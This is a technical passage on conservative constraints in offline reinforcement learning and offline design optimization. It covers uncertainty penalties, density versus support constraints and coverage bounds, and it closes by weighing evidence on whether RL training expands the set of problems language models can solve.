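A penalty's safety therefore depends on its weight, λ. Yu and colleagues' theoretical λ is large enough because, at the maximum total variation distance of 1, the penalty equals the largest possible future reward. A hand-tuned λ may be much smaller.

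The drawback of a hard threshold is that it rules out every plan that passes through an unknown pair, even if the plan soon returns to familiar states. A penalty allows a few risky actions when the predicted gain is large enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two. Its penalty is proportional to the uncertainty inside the familiar region. Outside that region, the penalty is as large as the highest possible value and the simulated run ends, so no predicted gain can outweigh it.

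None of these rules help if the uncertainty estimate is too low. Suppose the networks' predictions agree on the ramp, so that u for the second move is 0.2 instead of 2.0. MOReL then labels the move known and values the ramp at 12. MOPO would need a λ above 60 to choose the aisle. At that λ, the aisle's value would be below −12.

Networks trained on the same data can easily agree on a wrong prediction. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a variant of MOReL that defines the known pairs using every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. An ensemble of four includes only four of these models. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), uncertainty usually correlates strongly with prediction error outside the data, but inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalized methods perform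 worse. As with support measures, the correlation is less reassuring when an optimizer is searching for the exceptions, where uncertainty is low but error is high.

### Results on robots and in world models

Kidambi and colleagues compared published scores on 12 D4RL datasets, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. MOReL averaged 64, CQL 55 and MOPO 37. MOPO did better than MOReL on all four datasets from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and MOReL did better on the other eight. This doesn't show that MOReL's hard threshold is better than MOPO's penalty, because the two methods also measure uncertainty and train their policies differently.

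Yu and colleagues also tested tasks that require behavior outside the recorded data. They took records of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to encourage jumping. MOPO's average return was 4,017, while the best recorded run earned 1,809. The same method without a penalty averaged 2,971, with much more variation between runs. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO averaged 2,531 and the version without a penalty averaged 14, while the best recorded run earned 2,312. The best method without a dynamics model reached 2,333, so MOPO's advantage over it was modest.

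Researchers now often call a learned dynamics model a *world model*, especially when it is large. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) used MOPO's penalty with a world model of a four-legged robot. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in a separate simulation, but it also lowered the reward in the model. The paper mainly contributed a way to train the model on simulated runs of varying length. The resulting model made coherent predictions for 160 steps, while one trained on runs of a fixed length did not. But policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference, so better long-range predictions don't necessarily lead to better policies.

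*WOMBET* (2026) applies the penalty while planning and derives a lower bound like MOPO's. It also keeps updating its world model with data from the new task, so it isn't purely offline. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets the penalty as planning for the worst dynamics within some average distance of the learned ones, but proposes doing without explicit penalties.

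Even with a larger world model, a lower bound still requires an error estimate that is high enough wherever the policy can go. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that single networks tend to be overconfident outside their data. The requirement is probably hardest to check for models that predict video, because support measures can fail badly on images.

### Sampling designs that resemble the data

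People who design proteins, molecules or robot shapes often have a fixed dataset too. A surrogate model predicts a property of each design, and the optimizer proposes new designs in one batch instead of choosing a sequence of actions.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, start with a generative model p₀(x) of the data. They want to sample designs from p₀ on the condition that the property y exceeds some threshold t. By Bayes' rule, the target distribution is

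**p(x | y ≥ t) ∝ p₀(x) × P(y ≥ t | x)**

where the surrogate supplies the last factor. This is the same formula as the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reward of ln P(y ≥ t | x).

Designs above a useful threshold are so rare under p₀ that ordinary sampling would almost never find one. The method, CbAS, therefore raises the threshold gradually:

1. Sample designs from a search model q, which starts as a copy of p₀.
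2. Set the threshold from the predictions for these samples, for example at the highest one.
3. Give each sample the weight [p₀(x)/q(x)] × P(y ≥ t | x).
4. Refit q to the weighted samples and repeat.

The ratio p₀/q reduces the weight of designs that q produces more often than the data justify. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) calls this an "implicit trust region". But raising the threshold can undo this protection. Suppose design A has a probability of 1% under p₀ and, according to the surrogate, a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, while design B has a probability of one in a million and a 100% chance. Multiplying these probabilities makes A 1,000 times as likely as B. If a higher threshold cuts A's chance to one in 100 million and B's stays near 100%, B becomes 10,000 times as likely as A. An overconfident surrogate makes this reversal more likely because it gives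 ordinary designs almost no chance of exceeding their predicted values.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on protein fluorescence. They fitted a model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the true brightness, then trained the surrogates on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth. CbAS found brighter proteins than seven other methods. With the methods that ignored p₀, predicted brightness rose while the simulated true brightness stayed low.

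### Lowering predictions where the optimizer goes

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do without a generative model. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs and take 50 steps in the direction that raises the surrogate's prediction. They then train the surrogate to minimize

**½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction at the points reached − average prediction on the data)**

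The final search starts from the best recorded design and also stops after 50 steps. This keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

We apply a simplified version to the farmer's data, with one step of length 1 and α = 0.1. The steps move doses of 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, and the best straight line changes from 0.75x to 0.2 + 0.35x. Starting from a dose of 1, the search takes one step to 2, the true optimum, where the new line predicts a profit of 0.9 and the true profit is 1. If the search continued to 5, the line would predict 1.95, but the farmer would lose 1.25. With α at about 0.19, the line is flat and the search stays at 1.

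Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction at the points the search reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function changes at a limited rate and uses a simplified theory of neural networks. The model can still overestimate individual points. The algorithm adjusts α only until the average prediction at the points reached exceeds the average prediction on the data by no more than a set amount, and the resulting α may be too small for the theorem to apply. In tests, the search remained stable even beyond 50 steps, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

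### Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on eight design tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the best one, averaged over eight runs. "Gradient ascent" starts from the best recorded designs and takes 200 steps uphill on an ordinary surrogate. COMs are conservative objective models.

| Task | Best recorded | Gradient ascent | CbAS | COMs |
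|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drug molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Ant robot shape | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| D'Kitty robot shape | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 2.06 |

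COMs improved on the best recorded design in all eight tasks, CbAS in six and gradient ascent in four. CbAS did worst on the Hopper controller, which has 5,126 inputs and only 3,200 recorded designs, probably too few to train a good generative model. Autofocused CbAS, which retrains the surrogate to be accurate where the search currently is, scored lower than the original CbAS in six tasks.

The benchmark scores each method by the best of its 128 designs. This suits a laboratory that can test them all, but a method can score well even if its other 127 designs are terrible. The results table also lists identical averages and standard deviations for two quite different methods on three tasks, which is probably a copying error.

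For the drug and superconductor tasks, the "true" score comes from a random forest, another model fitted to data. It averages recorded values, so it can't score any design above the best one in its data, and it would give an impossible material an ordinary score. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may be inaccurate but accept this to keep the benchmark practical.

The two DNA tasks are the closest to laboratory tests, because they use known binding strengths for every possible sequence. COMs had no advantage over gradient ascent on the 8-letter task, and on the 10-letter task their lead was smaller than the variation between runs. But the 8-letter data include about half of all possible sequences, far more than in most real design problems.

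Some tasks are not useful for comparing methods. In the 2021 tests of COMs, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865 on designing a fluorescent protein, including some that did not restrict the optimizer.

Kim and colleagues note in their 2025 review that evaluation tends to become more expensive, and the underlying mechanisms less well understood, as tasks move from formulas to engineering to science. Researchers still rely on learned scores for proteins. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) uses a neural network both to select mostly dim proteins for the training data and to score the final designs. A high score means the network predicts a bright protein, but only a laboratory measurement could show whether the protein glows.

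## Performance given up by staying inside the domain

A restriction that protects an optimizer from its model's errors can also exclude the best solution. Staying within the old doses costs the farmer 0.25 in profit. For a policy, the performance lost depends on how often the good actions appear in the data, as well as whether they appear at all. A density constraint can therefore reduce performance much more than a support constraint, which allows any recorded action, however rare.

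### A good action that is rare in the data

Suppose an old policy picks action A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. A earns nothing and B earns 1. Under a support constraint, the new policy can pick B every time, for an average reward of 1. If we instead limit KL(new‖old) to 0.5 nats, it can pick B at most 22% of the time.

| Limit on KL(new‖old), in nats | Highest average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
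| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4.61 (ln 100) | 1 |

The choice of measure also affects how often B is allowed. A limit of 0.5 on KL(old‖new) allows B up to 42% of the time, while the same limit on total variation distance allows it up to 51%.

The density constraint provides some protection in return. If the few records of B were misleading and B really earned −1, the support-constrained policy would earn −1, while the policy limited to 0.5 nats would earn −0.22.

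### Joining parts of different paths

A policy can beat every recorded path without taking any untested actions. Suppose Ana and Ben each drive a robot once through a maze, from the entrance to a crossing and then to the exit. Ana reaches the crossing in 3 moves and the exit in 9 more. Ben takes 8 moves to reach the crossing and 4 more to reach the exit. Both paths take 12 moves, but a policy that follows Ana's path to the crossing and Ben's path from there to the exit takes only 7.

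A method that learns values can find this path. It learns that the better recorded way out from the crossing takes 4 moves, then uses that number to value the moves that lead to the crossing, including Ana's. Copying the better of the two complete paths takes at least 12 moves.

A density constraint reduces performance only slightly here. The data split evenly between two choices at the entrance and again at the crossing, so a limit of 0.5 nats per state lets the policy make the better choice about 95% of the time and finish in 7.5 moves on average. When the good action was rare, the same limit reduced the reward by 78%.

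Joining paths works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. If Ana's fast route drains the battery and the records don't include battery level, the robot may not be able to follow Ben's route out.

D4RL's AntMaze tasks test this kind of joining with a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows averages of the scores Mao and colleagues report for the four medium and large mazes.

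| Method | Type of constraint | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | density | 0 |
| CQL | density | 31 |
| BCQ | support | 2 |
| BEAR | support | 2 |
| SPOT | support | 56 |
| IQL | recorded actions only | 59 |
| ANQ (their own method) | neighborhoods of recorded actions | 66 |

The type of constraint does not predict these scores well. BCQ and BEAR have looser constraints than IQL in principle, but they almost never solve these mazes. An algorithm can fail to find a good policy even when its constraint allows one.

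### How well the data cover a policy

Theorists measure this with a *coverage coefficient*. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for a given policy as the smallest number C for which

**(policy's share of time on s and a) ≤ C × (data's share of records with s and a)**

holds for every state s and action a. The policy's share gives more weight to early steps if future rewards are discounted.

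If the data come from the policy itself, C is 1. For the policy that always picks B, C is 100. If we ignore discounting, each move on the joined path makes up 1/7 of that path and 1/24 of the data, so C is about 3.4. If the policy uses an action that isn't in the data, C is infinite.

The coefficient can grow very quickly when reaching one good choice depends on having made the earlier ones. Suppose a task needs ten good choices in a row, and the old policy makes each one 10% of the time. C is 10 if the policy reaches all ten decision points whatever it chose earlier. But if it reaches each point only by choosing well at all the earlier ones, the last good choice appears in only one in 10 billion runs, so C is 10 billion.

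### Why pessimism competes with the best covered policy

Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, as MOPO does. In the simplest version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze, there is one decision with K possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The method picks the action with the highest

**average recorded reward − √(log(2K/δ) / 2n)**

where n is the number of records for that action and δ is the accepted chance that some penalty is too small.

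Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records. One dependable action accounts for 9,900 of them and always earns 0.5. Each of 100 other actions has one record and earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. By luck, about 25 of these will have an observed average of 1. A method that chooses the highest observed average would pick one of them, though its true average is only 0.25. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 2.04 for an action with one record and 0.02 for the action with 9,900, so the pessimistic method picks the dependable action.

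Given enough data, the method's loss compared with any action whose coverage coefficient is C is at most

**2√(C log(2K/δ) / N)**

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where N is the total number of records. In the example with A and B, C is 100 for B. With δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.42 after 10,000 records and 0.042 after a million.

The guarantee applies to every recorded action at once, so the method does nearly as well as the best action the data cover well. It doesn't apply to an action with no records, even if that action is the best. Collecting more data with the same policy reduces the loss relative to covered actions, but not the performance lost by excluding the others.

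### The limits of any method

No method can do much better in general. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C is at least 2, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected loss is at least a constant times √(C/N). With 10,000 records and C = 100, a dataset contains about 100 records of the good action. Their average can easily be off by 0.05, which is too much to distinguish two actions that are nearly equally good.

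*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for sequential decisions whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Its pessimistic algorithm matches the lower bound except for factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. The algorithm doesn't require the new policy to stay close to the old one. The paper calls the result a "best effort" given the dataset.

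These factors can be large. For general problems with finitely many states, Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee requires 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as their lower bound, or 10,000 times as much when γ = 0.99. They expect that a more careful penalty could remove this gap.

Worst-case bounds might also exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary problems. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) therefore proves a lower bound for each individual problem. Roughly, every state and action that the best policy uses contributes

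**(best policy's share of time there) × √(variance of the outcome / number of records there)**

A rare action with a very noisy outcome contributes a lot, while an action whose outcome never varies contributes nothing.

Pessimism isn't always the best choice. When C is below 2 and there is only one state, the best action makes up more than half the data, so picking the most common action has a loss that falls exponentially with N. No setting of the pessimistic penalty is optimal both in that case and when C is large. With two or more states, however, copying the most common action in each state can leave the loss at 0.2 or more on some problems with C = 1.2, however large N is.

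### How much a density constraint can gain

Mao and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a density constraint allows. Suppose the total variation distance between the new policy π and the behavior policy β is at most √ε, or the KL divergence in either direction is at most 2ε. Then

**return of π ≤ return of β + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √ε**

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The limit starts from the behavior policy's return, so a poor behavior policy lowers it.

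Suppose R_max = 1 and the total variation distance is 0.01, so that √ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the new policy can gain at most 2. If the behavior policy earns 3, the new one can't earn more than 5. With γ = 0.99, the formula is uninformative because it allows a gain of 200 although no return can exceed 100. In general, this happens once the distance reaches (1 − γ)/2.

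Comparing the two policies step by step gives a tighter limit. If they are within 0.01 of each other in every state, we can match their random choices so that they agree with at least 99% probability at each step. Their rewards can differ only from the first disagreement onward. This limits the gain to about 0.92 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99.

Some problems reach these limits. Suppose one action opens a door, and every step from then on earns 1. A behavior policy that never opens the door earns 0, while a policy that opens it with probability 0.01 at each step earns 50 when γ = 0.99. In a long task, a policy can therefore stay very close to the behavior policy at every step and still do much better, or much worse if opening the door led to losses instead.

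### Data that vary more in some places

A density constraint usually has the same strength in every state. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that this fits real data poorly. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto highways in many ways, some of them dangerous. A good policy should copy drivers closely at red lights but choose the best of their behaviors when merging.

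Suppose a robot has to cross a room and then a narrow hallway. In the room, the best action is worth 1 more than the others, but only 1% of the recorded moves use it. In the hallway, the value network wrongly rates a crash 1.5 higher than the safe move, and the estimated behavior policy gives the crash a probability of one in 10,000. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty for departing from the behavior policy.

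| Weight on the penalty | Good action in the room | Crash in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89% | 69% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 0.9% |

No single weight works well in both places. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.1% would allow the good action and forbid the crash.

Singh and colleagues tested a similar case in a 24-by-16 grid maze. The recorded moves always led toward the goal in the hallways but mostly led away from it in the rooms. CQL failed at every constraint strength the researchers tried, and so did AWR, which imitates recorded actions with more weight on the better ones. With a strong constraint, the policies copied the aimless moves in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit the hallway walls.

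They also derived a limit on how much a density constraint can improve on the behavior policy at a given level of safety, even when the constraint's strength is chosen optimally. The limit depends on how unevenly the new policy departs from the behavior policy across states, with more weight on states that are rare in the data. A new policy can depart far from the behavior policy without tightening this limit if it departs by a similar amount in every state.

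The proposed remedy, ReDS, changes CQL's penalty. CQL raises the values of recorded actions, including common but poor ones. ReDS trains an additional policy to find those poor actions and lowers their values to compensate. The learned policy can then concentrate on good actions where the recorded actions vary, while ReDS still penalizes actions outside the data.

The table compares CQL with and without ReDS. "Unevenness" is the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a CQL policy and the behavior policy. The maze rows show averages over a medium and a large maze.

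| Task | Unevenness | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, data with uneven noise | 18 | 48.5 | 63 |
| Mazes, data with uneven bias | 9 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 49 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, easy bin sorting | 8 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, hard bin sorting | 60 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped on the three tasks with the most uneven data and made little difference on the other two. It also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games, using data from policies that chose different actions in some states. The ordinary D4RL mazes have an unevenness of only about 2, which may explain why support constraints seemed largely unnecessary in earlier tests on D4RL.

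Singh and colleagues built these datasets to show the problem, so the results don't measure how common it is. For the mazes and the robot arm, they also picked each method's best saved version by its true performance, which a developer with only offline data couldn't do. Two earlier methods that they class as support constraints, BEAR and EDAC, scored zero on all four maze datasets, so the gains come from this particular way of loosening CQL rather than from support constraints in general.

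### Sweeps of constraint strength

Performance usually rises and then falls as a constraint is strengthened. Mao and colleagues found this with ANQ, whose search radius controls the strength. With a radius near zero, the method could use only recorded actions, so it missed improvements. As the radius grew, performance rose, then fell as the value estimates increased, and in some runs the estimates diverged.

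The constraint strength that keeps a policy closest to the data may not give the best performance. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the weight α on CQL's penalty in a task where a simulated robot arm moves two cubes. They measured the fraction of the policy's actions that fell outside a region containing about 95% of the actions from a policy that imitates the data. This fraction was lowest at α = 2, but the success rate was highest at α = 10. At higher weights, the success rate fell and the policy didn't move any closer to the data.

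This is surprising, because a stronger constraint should keep the policy closer to the data. Han and colleagues prove that, for their own formula, increasing the strength never makes the policy's actions less typical of the data on average. But their proof holds the value estimates fixed, whereas CQL's weight changes them. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers all the values together, until the policy can no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

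The result comes from one algorithm on one task, and the measure of closeness is crude because it reduces each action to two dimensions and compares it with an imitation of the behavior policy instead of the policy itself. Lin and colleagues point out that it isn't a formal test of whether an action is out of distribution. The gap between 2 and 10 may be partly an artifact, but it is still a good reason not to set a constraint's strength by closeness to the data alone.

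They also tested a simpler method, in which an imitation policy proposes N actions and a separately trained value network picks the one with the highest estimated value. N works like a constraint, since one proposal gives pure imitation and more proposals let the method reach rarer actions. The table shows success rates in percent. The "transitive" value network builds its estimates for long routes from its estimates for shorter ones.

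| N | Two cubes, IQL values | Two cubes, transitive values | Puzzle, IQL values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | 19 | 32 |
| 4 | 77 | 26 | 64 |
| 8 | 69 | 19 | 76 |
| 16 | 69 | 12 | 78 |
| 32 | 62 | 11 | 76 |

Pure imitation gives up nearly all the achievable performance on these tasks, and letting the value network choose among four proposals recovers most of it. Picking at random from 32 proposals succeeded 7% of the time on the two-cube task, so the gain comes from the network's choice. On that task, the success rate falls with more than four proposals, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain an action that the network overrates.

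The best N also varied between tasks in the same environment. In one large maze, IQL's values worked best with 16 proposals for one goal and with a single proposal for three others. Lin and colleagues chose N for each task using the success rates measured on that task, so their main results for these methods are somewhat optimistic.

Like BCQ, this method can miss rare good actions. If an action makes up 1% of the data, even 32 proposals will include it only about 28% of the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that missing or extremely rare actions limit performance.

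### Why the price is hard to measure from inside

All these experiments measure performance by running the policies in a simulator. People who have only a fixed dataset can't do that, and they can't tell from the dataset alone how much performance they give up by staying inside it. Suppose the problem with A and B also has an action C that the old policy never took. The dataset would be the same whether C earned 0 or 10, but staying inside it would give up nothing in the first case and 9 in the second.

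Knowledge from other sources can put an upper bound on the performance given up. If no reward can exceed 1.2, always picking B gives up at most 0.2. A limit on how fast the true value changes also gives a bound. If the farmer knows that one more unit of fertilizer never adds more than 1 to profit, then widening the range from [0,1] to [0,2] can't gain more than 1, and the actual gain is 0.25. But trials on [0,1] can't confirm that the limit on the slope holds outside that range.

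The farmer can also measure how much profit a tighter limit would give up. Limiting the dose to 0.5 would reduce profit from 0.75 to about 0.44, so widening the range from 0.5 to 1 added about 0.31. That gain may suggest trying another half unit, but the farmer would be extrapolating again. A trial at 1.1 would provide better evidence, if the farmer can afford a bad result.

Engineers have the same difficulty with conservative limits, such as ACI 318's cap on the square root of concrete strength. Without the cap, the formula would give 14,000-psi concrete about 18% more shear strength than the code normally allows. Designers lose that much only if the formula still holds for concrete this strong, and the tests needed to show that are missing.

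## Whether the constraint rules out novel solutions

People often want an AI system to find a new proof, drug or engine. A constraint that keeps the system close to existing data might rule out such solutions. How much it rules out depends on what makes a solution new.

### Three kinds of novelty

A solution can be a new combination of familiar steps, like the 7-move route that joined Ana's path to Ben's. It can also be a rare output of the existing model, such as a response it would give one time in a million. Or it can lie in a region that no data cover, where the patterns in the data may stop holding. For the farmer, every dose above 1 was in such a region.

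What a constraint rules out also depends on whether it applies to single steps or to whole solutions. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the model picks each right step 20% of the time. A rule that allows any step with a probability above 1% allows the entire proof. But the whole proof has a probability of 0.2^10, about one in 10 million, so a rule that allows only solutions with a probability above one in a million forbids it.

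| Kind of novelty | Constraint on single steps | Constraint on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar steps | allows it | usually forbids it |
| Rare output of the existing model | allows it if no single step is too rare | forbids it below the threshold |
| Regime without data | forbids it, if the estimate of support is accurate | forbids it, if the estimate of support is accurate |

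The looser rule gives less protection, because familiar steps can be dangerous together. Suppose a hospital's records include many patients who took one of two drugs but none who took both, and the combination is poisonous. A rule about steps forbids the second drug for a patient already taking the first only if the recorded state includes current medication. Otherwise both prescriptions look familiar, and the rule allows them.

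For a language model, the state is all the text so far. The same text almost never occurs twice, so whether a step counts as familiar depends on how the model generalizes from similar text. The model gives every text some probability, so even a description of an untested reactor is inside its exact support. Limiting how unusual the text can be therefore only loosely restricts the model to describing things that people understand.

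### Base models with many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models abilities they did not already have. Most of the evidence comes from training with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

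Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on math, code and visual problems. The math models included Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion). The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

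Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, falls from 99.9% to 56%.

A model given many attempts could also guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning is already present in the base model, which limits what the trained model can do.

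In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked which individual questions each model solved, with up to 16,384 attempts at each question. One test case was ProRL, a training method that Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025 as evidence that long training expands a model's abilities. Comparing the base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the second version of the ProRL-trained model, Wu and colleagues counted 2,388 questions that both solved, 48 that only the trained model solved, and 175 that only the base model solved.

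These figures partly support both sides. The trained model solved some questions that the base model did not, but it failed on more than three times as many that the base model had solved. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles not included in these counts, the first version of the trained model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

### Why resetting the reference matters

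ProRL uses a KL penalty, but it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each reset lets the policy move further from the original. Suppose a correct response has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the penalty's weight β is 0.2. If training reaches the optimum for the current reference before each reset, the response's probability rises as follows:

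| References used so far | Probability of the response |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |

The policy is then about 10 nats from the original model, but it ended each stage within 2.4 nats of the reference used for that stage. Resetting the reference can therefore move the boundary. This helps if the reward is reliable, but a mistaken reward could make a rare harmful response common in the same way.

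### From 0% to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, designed a cleaner test using a programming language that no model could have seen. They based it on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colors on a tape. In one family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a particular color sequence.

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. Training with a reward only for fully correct programs also failed, because every attempt got the same reward and the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then used two stages:

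1. They rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Fully correct programs remained extremely rare, but the model started to make partial progress.
2. They switched to a reward only for fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then success rose suddenly.

The trained model solved the whole family, with 742 problems used for training and another 100 for testing.

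However, a base model with a nonzero probability of success could still fail all 128 attempts at a problem. If that probability were 2.3%, this would happen about 5% of the time. The 100 test problems together provide stronger evidence. If each had 128 independent attempts, the 12,800 failures put the average probability below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300, with 95% confidence. An average of one in 10,000 would still be consistent with these results.

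Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's base model solved only 32% of a set of dice problems within 128 attempts but all of them within 8,192. Training can find solutions too rare to appear in a short test because it makes many attempts. With Sun and colleagues' default settings of 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, 450 steps produce about 346,000 attempts.

The base model gives every finite program a nonzero probability, so whether the constraint rules out a solution depends on how rare that solution was. If the average probability was below 0.023%, a policy that always solves these problems must be at least 8.4 nats from the base model on average. A strict KL budget would have ruled out such a policy, but the 20-nat budget that Cohen and colleagues tested might have allowed it.

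### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies suggest that gains and losses happen at the same time. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the data, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

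They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. The algorithm makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 much, but it does make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Those updates had no correct answers to reinforce, so they could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

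Their full method raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it stayed within half a percentage point of the base model.

Chen and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a penalty can't have caused these losses. Theory also gives little reason to blame one. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal KL-regularized policy multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. The set of questions it can solve at a given threshold therefore can't shrink and may grow. Lee and colleagues cite a theorem that ordinary training can't add to the practical support. The two results are compatible because that theorem concerns training that learns only from responses it happens to sample, rather than an ideal update.

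Sampling can also explain why models lose solutions. If the correct approach has a probability of 1%, eight attempts all miss it 92% of the time, and the model may converge on another approach before it ever samples the correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it mostly made existing solutions more reliable if the model had already been trained on worked answers to the same questions. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

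Other results favor the skeptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and solved afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The same paper found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

A solution's absence from a small sample is weak evidence that it is novel. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a trained model used fewer strategies overall, but that some of them didn't appear in 16 responses from the base model. A strategy that the base model uses 17% of the time still has a 5% chance of being absent from 16 responses.

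### Recombination works better than new regimes

The case that novel solutions remain possible is strongest for new combinations of learned skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three operations and tested them on chains of two to eight. On combinations the models hadn't seen, those trained with reinforcement learning scored about 40 percentage points higher on average than those trained only on worked examples. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar reuse of skills in a game where players combine numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and with calculation structures that were absent from it, although some structures remained difficult.

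Making each step more reliable can make a whole solution much more likely. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance of each correct step in the ten-step proof from 20% to 80%, the chance of the whole proof rises from one in 10 million to 11%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this is how training makes previously inaccessible solutions accessible. It would also explain why constraining steps can allow far more novelty than constraining whole solutions.

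Learning each step isn't always enough, though. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a small model learned two operations separately but scored 0% on problems that required both, and reinforcement learning didn't help. Reinforcement learning did improve the results once the pretraining data included a modest share of combined problems.

Sun and colleagues also tested their models on programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on new combinations, such as a rotating object in a rotating box, but kept failing on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

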